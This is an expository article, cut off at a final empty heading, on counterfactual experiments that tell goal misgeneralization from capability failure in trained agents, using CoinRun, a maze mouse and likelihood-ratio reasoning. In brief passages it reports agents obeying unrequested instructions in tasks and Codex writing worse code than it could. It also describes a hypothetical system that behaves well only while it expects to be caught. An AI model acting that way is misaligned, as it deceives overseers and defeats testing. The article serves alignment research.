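# Telling Goals from Skills in Trained Agents: Counterfactual Environment Tests

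## Why a failure can be blamed on goals or on skills

Counterfactual environment tests are experiments for finding out why a trained artificial agent failed to do what its developers trained it to do. The agent might be a network that plays a video game, or a language model that edits files and runs programs. It may have been pursuing a different goal, or it may have had the right goal but lacked the skill to achieve it. These two kinds of failure often look the same, so the experimenter changes the agent's surroundings until the two explanations predict different behavior, then observes what the agent does.

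Teachers face a similar question with children who read badly, who may lack the skill or may not care to make the effort. *Testing a Model for Assessment and Intervention Decision-Making for Students* (Egan, 2014) describes a quick check that VanDerHeyden and Witt proposed in 2008. The child reads once for a baseline score, and the tester then promises a reward for beating it. If accuracy rises by 15% or more, the tester concludes that the child has the skill but won't make the effort. Otherwise, the tester concludes that the child lacks the skill. Egan tried this on six first-graders who read poorly and misbehaved in class, and all six came out as lacking the skill.

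The result decides what help the child gets. *Using Brief Assessments to Select Math Fluency and On-task Behavior Interventions*, describing 2004 work by Duhon and colleagues, explains that rewards suit a child who can do the work but won't, and teaching suits a child who can't. But a child who doesn't want the prize won't improve either, and will be given lessons on words he or she already knows. To learn about the child's skill, the tester has to assume something about what the child wants.

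### Why the reward need not become the goal

An agent's *policy* is the rule that maps what it observes to the actions it takes. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, write it as π(a | x), the probability of action a given input x. In most current agents the rule is a neural network, whose behavior depends on its weights, a very large set of adjustable numbers. A *reward function* is a rule that scores outcomes, for instance one point for each apple collected and minus one for each collision with a monster. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts repeatedly in its *training environments*, the reward function scores the results, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers can then run the finished policy in a *test environment*, which may differ from anything in training.

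The reward function is part of the training process, and the policy need not contain a copy of it. Training keeps weights that score well, and quite different weights can score well. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes two settings of the weights, θ₁ and θ₂, that both perform well on the training data but behave differently on the test data. Since the training score doesn't distinguish between them, which one training produces depends on the network's inductive biases (its built-in tendency toward some patterns over others) and on chance, such as the random initial values of the weights.

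The *intended goal* is the outcome the developers wanted the reward to make the agent pursue. A *proxy goal* is an outcome that coincided with the intended goal in training but may not elsewhere. Shah and colleagues produced a proxy goal in the environment with apples and monsters. Their agent could also pick up shields, which earned no points but destroyed any monster that ran into the agent. They trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present and a shield was nearly always worth having. Then they ran it for 200 steps. Trained agents often clear the board of monsters after the first 25 steps, which makes shields useless from then on, but this agent kept collecting them at the expense of apples.

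Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that an agent may learn a proxy instead of the intended goal because the proxy depends on simpler features or comes up more often, making it easier to learn. They compare this to evolution, which selects for descendants but has produced people who care more about food and love. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, used the same comparison to warn against equating a system's incentives with the objective that shaped it. A given training run won't necessarily end in a proxy, and *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the outcome as something to predict, using agents from over 100 training pipelines and more than 250 unfamiliar environments for each.

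### Four combinations of wanting and being able

In a given environment, a trained agent pursues either the intended goal or a proxy, and it either can or cannot bring about the intended outcome.

| What the agent pursues | Able to produce the intended outcome? | Result where the two goals coincide | Result where they come apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intended goal | Yes | Success | Success |
| The intended goal | No | Failure | Failure |
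| A proxy goal | Yes | Success | Failure |
| A proxy goal | No | Failure | Failure |

When the intended goal and another goal call for the same behavior, an agent's success depends on its skill, not on which of the two goals it has. A perfect training record is then good evidence of skill but doesn't show which goal the agent learned. When the goals call for different behavior, success shows, barring luck, that the agent has both the intended goal and the skill to achieve it. If the agent fails, it may lack the skill, have the other goal, or both. Skill can also change from one environment to the next, so a perfect training record doesn't prove that the agent will be skilled in a new environment.

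The division between goals and skills goes back at least to *2-D Robustness* (2019), in which Mikulik proposed "capabilities" and "alignment" as separate axes for describing how a system copes with new situations, and admitted that neither had an obvious measure. Measurements on recent agents suggest that the two vary separately. *No More, No Less* (2026) reports tests of language models that work through a command line and encounter both useful cues and instructions that the user never asked them to follow. GPT-5.5 had the highest task capability but comparatively low alignment with the task, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored about as well on alignment as on capability. Many of the misaligned agents finished the user's task and also followed the unrequested instructions.

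Here, an agent "wants" an outcome if assuming that it pursues that outcome predicts its behavior across environments better than the rival assumptions do. The word implies nothing about whether the agent has experiences. Shah and colleagues likewise define a goal as a task that the agent's behavior can be viewed as solving, whether or not the agent represents the goal internally or "desires" it. They add that behavior in one setting is usually consistent with several such goals, so the definition needs more than one environment to tell them apart.

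With that reading of "wants", the rival explanations of a given failure are these:

- The **goal hypothesis**: the agent could have produced the intended outcome in that environment, but it pursued another one.
- The **skill hypothesis**: the agent pursued the intended outcome in that environment, but it lacked the perception, knowledge or ability to reach it.

The goal explanation and the skill explanation each include a claim about what the agent can do and a claim about what it pursues, and a low score establishes neither claim. Both explanations can also be false, since an agent may pursue a proxy and also be unable to achieve the intended outcome, or may pursue nothing in particular.

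Counting knowledge as a skill follows Christiano, who imagines an assistant buying apples for an employer who prefers oranges. The assistant is trying to do what the employer wants but is wrong about what that is, which Christiano counts as a mistake by an aligned assistant. The distinction is harder to draw for a neural network. When an agent trained to fetch a coin runs past it to the end of a video-game level, Langosco and colleagues call this a failure of goals, yet they also suggest that the agent may not recognize the coin in its new place, which would be a failure of perception. But not recognizing the coin would not by itself explain such a purposeful run to the far wall, so the agent must also have some other goal.

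An agent can score low because it lacks a skill or because it doesn't fully use the skill it has. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, warn that consistent failure may reflect limited capability rather than the absence of a goal. Everitt and colleagues found that most of the language models they tested could estimate a block's height reasonably well from noisy measurements when that was the whole task, but did much worse when the estimate was one step in building a tower. Those models had the skill but didn't fully use it, although one could argue that coordinating several steps is a separate skill.

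### The Codex definition: no misalignment without ability

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI introduced Codex, a language model that writes computer programs from descriptions. The paper contains an early statement that calling a system misaligned requires proof that it is capable of the task. Informally, they call a system misaligned if it is "capable" of doing a task we want it to do but "chooses" not to. They call a system that lacks the ability "just incompetent".

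The more exact version concerns a model that outputs B where the user would prefer A. The model is *intent misaligned* if two further conditions hold:

1. It is capable of outputting A instead.
2. It is capable of distinguishing situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

The second condition rules out the assistant with the apples. "Capable" includes latent ability. A model counts as capable if someone can get it to do the task by rewording the prompt, by fine-tuning it (further training) on far less data than the original training used, or by some other technique that draws on abilities it already has. It also counts as capable if it can do a second task known to require the first. This last test is harder to use than it sounds, because the experimenter has to know that the model has no other way of doing the second task.

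Chen and colleagues applied the definition to Codex, which wrote worse code when the prompt contained subtle bugs than when it contained clean examples. Telling it to write correct code helped only a little, and the gap was wider for larger models. Their evidence for the first condition was the code Codex wrote after clean prompts. For the second, they assumed that a little fine-tuning would enable the model to detect the instruction to write correct code. They also considered the skill explanation that buggy prompts might be so unfamiliar that the model cannot write good code after seeing them. They thought this was unlikely to matter much, because the public code in its training data contains many similar bugs. That argument is reasonable, but a test would have been better.

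### Goal misgeneralization and capability failure

Researchers use two further terms for ways a trained agent can fail in a new environment. *Goal misgeneralization* means the agent acts capably but pursues a goal other than the intended one. *Capability failure* means it no longer acts competently toward any goal.

Shah and colleagues show both kinds of failure in a single agent. It moves through a three-dimensional world with obstacles and must visit colored spheres in an order that changes each episode. In training, a partner bot often visits the spheres in the right order, and the agent learns to follow it. When they flip the agent's view upside down, it gets stuck near the top of the map and does nothing coherent, which is a capability failure. When they leave the view unchanged but swap in a partner that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent avoids obstacles as well as before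 but follows the partner and keeps incurring penalties. They classify this as goal misgeneralization, with "imitate the demonstration" as the proxy.

The classification is plausible, but a skill hypothesis is also possible. The agent receives its past rewards as an observation, so in principle it could notice the penalties. Shah and colleagues list its capabilities as traversing the environment and imitating another agent. The intended behavior also requires the agent to stop following a bad guide and find the order by itself, and a skeptic can say that it never learned how to do this.

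This matters because the leading definitions disagree about whether the agent must have been able to achieve the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues require only that the agent earn little reward while acting in a goal-directed way, which they formalize by statistically comparing "agents" and "devices". Shah and colleagues also require that the agent could have achieved the intended goal in the new environment. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) likewise includes capability in its formal definition, so that the failure is "not just a capability failure". In the last row of the table, the agent competently pursues a proxy but could not have produced the intended outcome anyway. Langosco and colleagues would count this as goal misgeneralization, but Shah and colleagues would not.

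Experimenters can at least rule out general incompetence. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports more than low scores in levels where the two goals differed. It also reports that the policies performed well in levels where the goals coincided, and it measures how much proxy reward they earned where the goals differed. Both checks suggested a proxy goal. This evidence satisfies the looser definition, but it satisfies the stricter one only if the policies could also have reached the intended target in the levels where the goals differed.

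### Different repairs and different risks

If the goal is wrong, the usual remedy is to train in situations where the proxy and the intended goal call for different behaviour. Shah and colleagues removed the shield collector's fault by training an agent on episodes of 100 steps, long enough for it to experience a world without monsters. If the skill is missing, the agent needs more practice, better information or a larger network. Mistaking a wrong goal for a missing skill can do harm, because extra skill makes the agent better at pursuing the proxy. Mikulik concludes that for some systems we would prefer total confusion in a new situation to competence at the wrong objective.

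Failures are no easier to diagnose in language-model agents. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) includes an audit of 100 failed episodes in which agents had to work out a project's true requirements from the available evidence. In 72 of them the agent mishandled that evidence, and in 24 its behavior collapsed. Small open models collapsed so often that their near-zero scores measure a "capability floor", and better instructions would presumably help them little. The 72 episodes of mishandled evidence are harder to explain. In 21 episodes the agent's own check printed the violation, but the agent never made the corresponding edit. It may not have understood what the message implied, or it may have been pursuing something other than a correct project.

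Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent which capably pursues an incorrect goal can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, while a capability failure risks only accidents. The spheres are a small example, since following the bad partner earned a heavily negative score, while doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1. Shah and colleagues also describe a hypothetical system that has an undesired goal and knows that its developers may shut it down if it misbehaves. It would behave well for as long as it expected to be caught, even in an environment built to separate the goals, so success there would no longer show that an agent has the right goal.

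Researchers disagree about how common the dangerous kind of failure will be. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split the errors of language models into bias, the part that repeats from one attempt to the next, and variance, the part that changes. They found that variance made up a larger share of the errors the longer the models reasoned or acted, and they conclude that future failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The models they tested, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, are now well behind the best. Bias is also an imperfect sign of a wrong goal, because a model that always misreads the same symbol will make consistent errors too.

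*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives another reason for skepticism. It argues that no known example of goal misgeneralization comes close to what arguments for catastrophe require, and that many examples involve very simple systems. In one, an agent hoarded keys when only opening chests earned a reward, and the paper says any current language model can explain why that is a mistake. The first point is a fair description of the published examples. The point about language models is weaker, because explaining the mistake is a matter of knowledge. A model that could explain it and hoarded the keys anyway would be a good candidate for misalignment under the Codex definition.

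## How a test separates the two explanations

In every counterfactual test, the experimenter lists the explanations that might be true, works out what each one predicts in each environment, and runs the agent in the environments where the predictions differ. Such an environment is called a *discriminating condition*. If all the explanations predict the same behavior in an environment, running more episodes there won't help distinguish between them.

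Researchers sometimes skip the second step. *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* (Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues, 2024) describes rival models in cognitive science that make the same predictions under certain conditions. People noticed this only after running many experiments.

### Three hypotheses about a coin

Langosco and colleagues studied their coin-fetching agent in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Reaching the coin earns 10 points and ends the episode. In training the coin was always at the right-hand end, beside a wall. At least three hypotheses fit an agent that did well under those conditions:

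- It seeks the coin (a "coin seeker").
- It goes right (a "right-goer").
- It seeks the coin but recognizes it only beside the end wall (a "wall-dependent coin seeker").

The right-goer has a proxy goal, while the wall-dependent coin seeker has the intended goal but lacks a perceptual skill. The coin seeker runs past a moved coin because it has learned to expect the coin at the right-hand end and looks for it there, so we don't need a second goal to explain the run.

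| Environment | Coin seeker | Right-goer | Wall-dependent coin seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the right-hand end, as in training | Reaches the coin | Reaches the coin | Reaches the coin |
| Coin in the middle of the level, away from any wall | Goes to the coin | Runs to the right-hand end | Runs to the right-hand end |
| Coin on a ledge in the middle, with a copy of the end wall behind it | Goes to the coin | Runs to the right-hand end | Goes to the coin |

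Moving the coin into the open separates the coin seeker from the right-goer, but not the right-goer from the wall-dependent coin seeker, so it can't show whether the agent has the wrong goal or lacks a skill. Placing a copy of the wall beside the moved coin can help separate these two explanations. If the agent ignores the coin in the open but fetches it from beside the copied wall, it has a problem with perception. If it ignores the coin both times, "goes right" looks like a much better explanation, although a defender of the skill hypothesis could reply that the copy didn't look enough like the original. Testing that objection would require another environment.

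There are formal versions of this distinction between useful and useless environments. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* writes V^R(π; θ) for the total reward that policy π can expect in level θ under the reward function R, with later rewards counting for less. If R is the true goal and R̃ the proxy, a level is *non-distinguishing* when

argmax V^R̃(π; θ) ⊆ argmax V^R(π; θ)

In words, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. A level is *distinguishing* when at least one policy that is best for the proxy falls short of the best score on the true goal by more than a chosen constant C.

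The paper's example is a mouse that may have learned to go to the corner of a maze instead of to the cheese. Suppose two equally short routes lead to the corner and the cheese lies on one of them. The level counts as distinguishing because a corner-seeking mouse might take the other route. Such levels are good enough for training, since they penalize at least some of the policies that pursue the proxy, but they are poor tests, since a corner-seeking mouse could happen to choose the route with the cheese. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* defines a stricter condition, "substantial divergence", which requires at least one environment where *all* the policies that are best for the other goal do very badly on the intended one. Both definitions compare goals pursued with perfect skill, so neither covers an agent whose goal is the coin but that can't recognize it.

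### Weighing six coins out of ten

Real agents don't always behave as the table predicts. A coin seeker sometimes dies before reaching the coin, and a right-goer sometimes runs into a coin by accident. The experimenter therefore has to work out how probable the observed count is under each hypothesis. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the data under the first hypothesis divided by their probability under the second. According to the philosopher Ian Hacking's law of likelihood, as *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022) paraphrases it, the data support the first hypothesis over the second whenever this ratio exceeds 1.

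Suppose that a coin seeker would collect a moved coin in 90% of episodes, while a right-goer would hit it by accident in 55%. (These are made-up numbers.) The 55% is a *baseline rate*, meaning how often the outcome would occur if the agent ignored the target altogether. Langosco and colleagues estimated theirs by working out how often the agent would have touched an invisible coin. Now the agent collects six moved coins out of ten. The likelihood ratio for "goes right" over "seeks the coin" is

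(0.55⁶ × 0.45⁴) / (0.90⁶ × 0.10⁴) ≈ 0.001135 / 0.0000531 ≈ 21

Each coin the agent collects multiplies the odds on "goes right" by 0.55/0.90, or about 0.61. Each miss multiplies them by 0.45/0.10, or 4.5. Four misses are hard to explain if the agent is a coin seeker, even though it collected 60% of the coins. The ratio doesn't account for how plausible the hypotheses were beforehand, so someone who started out thinking a coin seeker ten times as probable as a right-goer would now think a right-goer about twice as probable.

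Now suppose the experimenter puts the coins on ledges, where an agent that goes right would hit them in only 10% of episodes and a coin seeker would still collect them in 90%. Each collected coin now divides the odds on "goes right" by 9, and each miss multiplies them by 9. Collecting the coin in six of ten episodes therefore favors "seeks the coin" by 81 to 1. The same score supported the opposite conclusion earlier because the coins were in different places.

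Six out of ten would be a strange result with the coins on ledges, because a coin seeker would score exactly six about 1% of the time and a right-goer about 0.01% of the time. It would be a reason to consider a third explanation, perhaps that the agent takes coins only when they are close by.

A low baseline rate also reduces the number of episodes the test needs. If the agent is a right-goer, the odds in favor of that hypothesis typically multiply by about 1.5 per episode when the baseline is 55%, and by about 5.8 when it is 10%. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 therefore takes around eleven episodes at the 55% baseline and around three at the 10% baseline.

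Biologists face the same design problem when they choose between models of a cell. *Model Selection in Systems Biology Depends on Experimental Design* describes a search for the experimental conditions that make two models' predictions differ most, as measured by the Hellinger distance. This distance is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions that never overlap. For a single CoinRun episode, the distance is 0.29 with the 55% baseline and 0.63 with the 10% baseline.

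These results depend on the 90% figure, which is an assumption about skill. If the moved coins were so hard to reach that even a coin seeker would collect only 60% of them, then collecting six out of ten would favor the coin-seeking explanation very slightly, by 1.05 to 1. The experimenter therefore needs separate evidence that the agent could have reached the coins, which a positive control can provide.

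It also helps to record different kinds of misses separately. An agent that just goes right should usually end up at the far wall when it misses the coin, whereas a coin seeker that misses it should usually have died or got stuck on the way. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* does this in its 276 two-object environments by separately counting the episodes in which the agent reached neither object.

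### Adding the hypothesis about perception

The wall-dependent coin seeker doesn't recognize a coin in the open, so it too would collect one only by accident, in 55% of episodes. Six out of ten is therefore as probable for it as for the right-goer, and the likelihood ratio between them stays at 1 however many episodes the experimenter runs, wherever the coins are placed away from a wall. If all three hypotheses start with a probability of one third, the result leaves the coin seeker with about 2%, and the right-goer and the wall-dependent coin seeker with about 49% each.

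An experimenter who had listed only "seeks the coin" and "goes right" would have reported odds of 21 to 1 for a wrong goal. Those odds are correct for those two hypotheses, but the data give no reason to prefer a wrong goal to poor perception. To distinguish between them, the experimenter has to run the copied-wall test. Suppose a right-goer would collect the coin there 10% of the time and a wall-dependent coin seeker 90% of the time. Collecting the coin in eight out of ten runs would then favor poor perception over "goes right" by about 530,000 to 1.

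This may make it too easy to defend an agent. *BREAKING THE LAW! (of likelihood)*, a 2014 post on the blog Error Statistics, makes the general objection that a person who looks for a better-fitting rival hypothesis after seeing the data will easily find one. For example, one could propose that the agent wanted exactly the six coins it took and meant to miss the other four. That hypothesis is silly, but it makes the result certain, so the likelihood ratio favors it over "goes right" by about 880 to 1.

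The objection is sound against anyone who relies on the ratio alone. The usual remedies are to write down the hypotheses before the test and to test any hypothesis added later in a new environment where it could fail. The wall-dependent coin seeker hypothesis can pass this check because it makes a definite prediction about the copied wall. Hacking later raised a different doubt, that a given ratio need not mean the same strength of evidence in different applications. *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* argues that calibration can fix this. Until someone calibrates the ratios for agents, ranking unrelated experiments by them would be unwise.

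### Agents and devices

Three hypotheses are manageable, but a general definition of goal misgeneralization has to allow for any goal the agent might have, or none. Langosco and colleagues based theirs on *Agents and Devices* (2018), by Orseau, McGill and Legg, which describes a system either as a *device*, by the rule that turns its inputs into outputs, or as an *agent*, by the outcome it tries to bring about. The paper treats the two descriptions as equally likely at first, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each from the path the system took.

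The agent description allows for mistakes by assuming that the system takes a best action for its goal with probability 1 − ε and some other action otherwise. It averages over values of ε from 0 to 1. Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a small grid with four balloons. It classified a system that ran in circles and one that turned whenever it met a wall as devices. It classified a system that headed straight for a balloon as an agent. It also classified as an agent a system that took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, so the method can detect a goal that a system pursues inefficiently.

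Another path led toward one balloon and then turned toward a different one. The device description fitted this path better when the agent description allowed only one goal per path. When Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change midway, the agent description fitted far better than the device description, so here too the result depended on which hypotheses were included.

Langosco and colleagues write τ for a trajectory, the sequence of situations and actions in an episode, and define two probabilities for it:

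p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

The first, p_agt(τ), is a weighted average, over all candidate reward functions R, of the probability that an agent pursuing R would produce the trajectory τ. The second, p_dev(τ), is the same kind of average over all candidate devices d. The weights η are the prior probabilities of each reward function or device. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new environment and the trajectories it produces there have, on average, a higher p_agt(τ) than p_dev(τ). The same calculation shows which goals best explain the trajectory.

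The test of the definition used a grid of 20 by 20 squares, where a goal was a single square to reach. A device could see only what kind of square lay ahead in the direction of its last move. The results are negative logarithms of probabilities, so a smaller number means a better explanation.

| Behavior | Agent, −log p_agt | Device, −log p_dev | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, system walks to it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
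| Goal moved, system walks to the old place (goal misgeneralization) | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| New starting point, system wanders at random (capability failure) | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, system walks to the new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

With natural logarithms, the gap between 14.1 and 30 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about eight million to one in favor of an agent. Neither description explains the wandering system well, but the device description fits slightly better.

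This is mainly a check on the formula, because Langosco and colleagues generated the trajectories with simple rules, such as taking the shortest path to the old goal, rather than with a trained network. The cases were also about as clear as possible. A real capability failure might look much more purposeful than 50 random steps.

A more serious problem for telling goals from skills is that the definition only separates coherent behavior from incoherent behavior, so it classes a coherent mistake about the target's location as a wrong goal. A system that is trying to reach the target but can't see that the target has moved will walk to the old location. Its trajectory is the same as the misgeneralizing system's, so it gets the same 14.1 and 30.

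One improvement is to describe the limits on the agent's skill more realistically. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that plans only a limited distance ahead, carries out that partial plan and then plans again. In one example, the agent wants a blue gem behind locked doors. It uses its first key to get closer, without realizing that it needs to collect two other keys, and never gets the gem. The method still infers that the agent wanted the blue gem. A model that allows only random slips would have more trouble, because this error was systematic.

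*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead models an agent with a given goal at every possible level of success, assuming that its behavior is otherwise as random as possible. The score is how much better than chance the best-fitting model predicts what the agent does. A mouse that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese's location predicts its behavior just as well.

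### Why the sums are out of reach

Langosco and colleagues say that their definition is of limited practical use because it is generally hard to choose sensible weights for the possible goals, and the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. To calculate how probable a trajectory is for an agent with a given goal, one has to know how that agent would behave, which means solving the whole task for that goal. Orseau and colleagues did this for four balloons. A 20-by-20 grid has at most 400 squares to try as goals, but if a goal could be any set of squares, there would be more than 10¹²⁰ goals to try.

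Training a network on each candidate reward function and observing what it does would model real agents more faithfully, but Langosco and colleagues reject this option as intractable. One of their training runs took about 30 hours on a graphics processor, so a thousand candidate goals would take about 30,000 hours. Devices are no easier to handle, since one for CoinRun would need a rule for every possible screen image. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoid some of the work by extending plans only as new actions come in, but they still have to approximate the final probabilities by sampling.

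Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, replace the sum with a classifier. They generate some policies by picking a random reward function and finding a nearly optimal policy for it, and others by picking a policy at random. They then train the classifier to tell the two groups apart and use its output to estimate the likelihood ratio. This takes far less computation, but it only estimates whether a policy pursues some goal, and a developer whose agent has missed the coin wants to know which goal it pursues.

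Most experimenters use a simpler method. Valentin and colleagues note that researchers can often simulate a model even when they can't compute the probability it assigns to the data. In CoinRun, an experimenter can write down two or three hypotheses, estimate how often the agent would reach the coin under each, and record only whether it did so in each episode. This discards most of the trajectory and omits any goal nobody thought of. Langosco and colleagues, for instance, acknowledge that their agent might have been heading for a tall, left-facing wall, and they made the end wall permeable to test this.

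## Moving the target to see whether the agent follows it

An agent that has always found its target in one place may have learned to go either to the target or to that place. An experimenter can find out which by moving the target and seeing whether the agent follows it. Psychologists used this kind of test on rats and infants long before anyone tried it on a neural network.

### Swapped toys and opposite starting points

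In 1998 the psychologist Amanda Woodward tested whether infants think a person reaching for a toy is after that particular toy. Infants watched an actor reach repeatedly for one of two toys that stood side by side. Woodward then switched the toys' positions, and the actor reached either for the same toy in its new place or for the other toy, which was now in the first toy's old place. Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect, and nine-month-olds looked longer when the actor reached for the other toy. Apparently they had expected her to go after the same toy wherever it was. Five-month-olds showed a similar but weaker pattern. As a control, other nine-month-olds saw an arm-sized inanimate object touch the toy, and they didn't show the pattern.

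*Agency Attribution in Infancy*, a later study, copied the precautions this design needs from Woodward. The toys were a ball and a bear, and the experimenters varied which one stood on the left so that a preference for one side couldn't produce the result. The reaching continued until the infant's total attention to three events in a row fell below half the total for the first three, or until the infant had seen 14 events.

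Whether an agent appears to follow the target can depend on what the experimenter measures. In *Actions Seen through Babies’ Eyes*, Daum, Attig and colleagues (2012) showed 24 nine-month-olds an animated fish that swam behind a disc and came out beside one of two toys. After the fish had gone to the same toy eight times in a row, they swapped the toys and timed how long the infants looked. The infants looked for an average of 9.57 seconds when the fish went to the new toy and 7.30 seconds when it went to the old one, and 19 of the 24 looked longer at the new toy. The researchers also recorded where the infants looked while the fish was still hidden. On the first trial after the swap, only six looked ahead to the old toy in its new place, while nine looked ahead to the old place and nine made no prediction in time. *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions* (2019), a multi-laboratory replication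 of a related test, also found that infants anticipate paths and not goals. A trained agent could likewise set off toward the old place and then turn toward the target, so the experimenter should decide in advance which part of its behavior counts.

Maze tests on rats are a closer parallel than Woodward's infant study, because they concern the animal's own behavior, while the infants were judging someone else's goal. In the 1940s Edward Tolman and colleagues asked whether a rat that finds food in a maze has learned where the food is or which way to turn. *Melamine disrupts spatial reversal learning and learning strategy* describes a modern version in a cross-shaped maze. Suppose the rat always starts in the south arm and finds food by turning right into the east arm. After six correct choices in a row, the experimenter starts it in the north arm. If the rat has learned the place, it turns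 left to reach the east arm, but if it has learned the turn, it goes right again and ends up in the west arm.

The experimenters reward the rat whichever arm it chooses, so the test doesn't teach it that one choice is correct. They also keep the room the same. In *Acute Low Alcohol Disrupts Hippocampus-Striatum Neural Correlate of Learning Strategy*, the rats stayed in the same maze and surroundings throughout, so they all had the same sensory and motivational experience. Rats' choices can still change with practice. Packard and McGaugh found in 1996 that most rats went to the same place as in training when tested after about a week of training, but most repeated the same turn when tested about a week later.

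A rat that turns the wrong way presumably wants food as much as the others do. The maze test therefore shows what guides the rat to the food, not that some rats have turning right as their goal. Similarly, an agent that runs past its coin may still have the coin as its goal.

### Moving the coin in CoinRun

The best-known version for trained agents is the 2022 experiment in which Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in CoinRun. Its steps are simple:

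1. Train the agent with the coin always at the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues used 100,000 computer-generated levels and 200 million time steps.
2. Freeze the policy, which means that its weights no longer change. Otherwise the agent could learn during the test that coins now turn up elsewhere.
3. Generate levels as before, but put the coin in a random place that the agent can reach. The enemies, obstacles, graphics and controls stay as they were.
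4. Run many episodes and record whether the agent reaches the coin, reaches the end of the level without it, or dies or gets stuck.
5. Compare the share of coins the agent collects with the baseline rate, the share it would have collected by accident.

The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. Agents from several training runs behaved the same way. Since the agent could evidently still play the game, Langosco and colleagues concluded that it had learned "move right" instead of "move to the coin".

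They measured how often agents died or got stuck in the training levels, where the coin was typically at the end. This shows that the agents could cross a level from left to right, but not that they could have made the jumps needed to reach the moved coins.

### Counting the coins an agent hits by accident

As a baseline, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would run past the coin to the end of the level if the coin were invisible. Their agent, trained with the coin always at the end, did this slightly less often than the baseline, so the coin may have influenced it somewhat.

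Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a more direct comparison by making the coin invisible. The agent earned nearly the same reward as when it could see the coin. If seeing the coin makes no difference to how often the agent reaches it, the agent isn't steering by the coin. They averaged the results over ten training runs and tested each agent on 1,000 episodes. They also used a different training algorithm and a network with memory, which Langosco and colleagues' network lacked, so the original result wasn't a quirk of one setup.

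Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) compared a standard trained agent in *CoinRun* with a program that chose at random among moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, and the program in 55.50%. If the program played as many levels, the gap of 3.63 percentage points is more than ten times its standard error, so luck can't explain it. The gap doesn't show that the agent was seeking coins, though, because an agent that has learned to avoid monsters and lava gets further than a random one and so passes more coins. Armstrong and colleagues suggested this explanation, then looked at what the agent did. In one level it jumped up and down against the right-hand wall forever, with the coin in plain view behind it.

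The invisible coin is a better baseline than a random program because it compares the agent with itself. The agent's skill at surviving is the same in both conditions, so it cancels out. A comparison with a random program mixes the effect of the coin with the effect of being good at the game.

Scores in this test also differ less than one might expect. Armstrong and colleagues, who were promoting a proprietary training method, used it to train another agent further until it went for the coin. This agent turned back for coins that the standard agent left behind, yet it got the coin in only 71.70% of levels. An agent that ignores the coin therefore gets it about 55% of the time, and one that seeks it about 72%. If those are the true rates and the agent just goes right, it takes around 78 episodes on average to reach odds of 100 to 1 in favor of that explanation. With the made-up figure of 90%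 for a coin seeker, it took around eleven. A developer who watches a dozen videos of an agent collecting coins learns very little unless some of those coins were well off the agent's route.

### Varying where the target was in training

An agent is less likely to keep heading for the target's old location if that location varied during training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, or about 2,000 out of 100,000, agents were much less likely to run past moved coins. Randomizing more levels helped further. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in the level.

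These results show that this kind of network can learn to fetch coins from unfamiliar places, and that a little evidence in training is enough. They are weaker evidence about the original agent. The agent trained on 2% random coins is a different agent, with different weights, and it may have acquired skills that the first one never had, such as recognizing a coin in the open or turning back for one. (Retraining the original agent briefly on moved coins comes closer to answering that question.)

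The habit was harder to break in a second environment, a maze in which a mouse looks for cheese. Langosco and colleagues first trained the mouse with the cheese always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They then trained other mice with the cheese placed at random in a region around the corner, varying the region's size from 1 to 16. The larger the region, the better the mice did with cheese anywhere in the maze. But the mice kept relying on location until the region was quite large, which somewhat surprised Langosco and colleagues because by then going to the corner no longer always led to the cheese.

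This seems less surprising given what the training rewarded. A mouse whose cheese is always near the corner can head for the corner and needs to see the cheese only for the last few steps. Such a mouse may want the cheese but search for it badly, or it may want to reach the corner and pick up cheese when it's close by. In either case it would run to the corner of a maze with the cheese far away, so that test can't distinguish the two explanations.

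### Testing whether the agent goes right or goes to the wall

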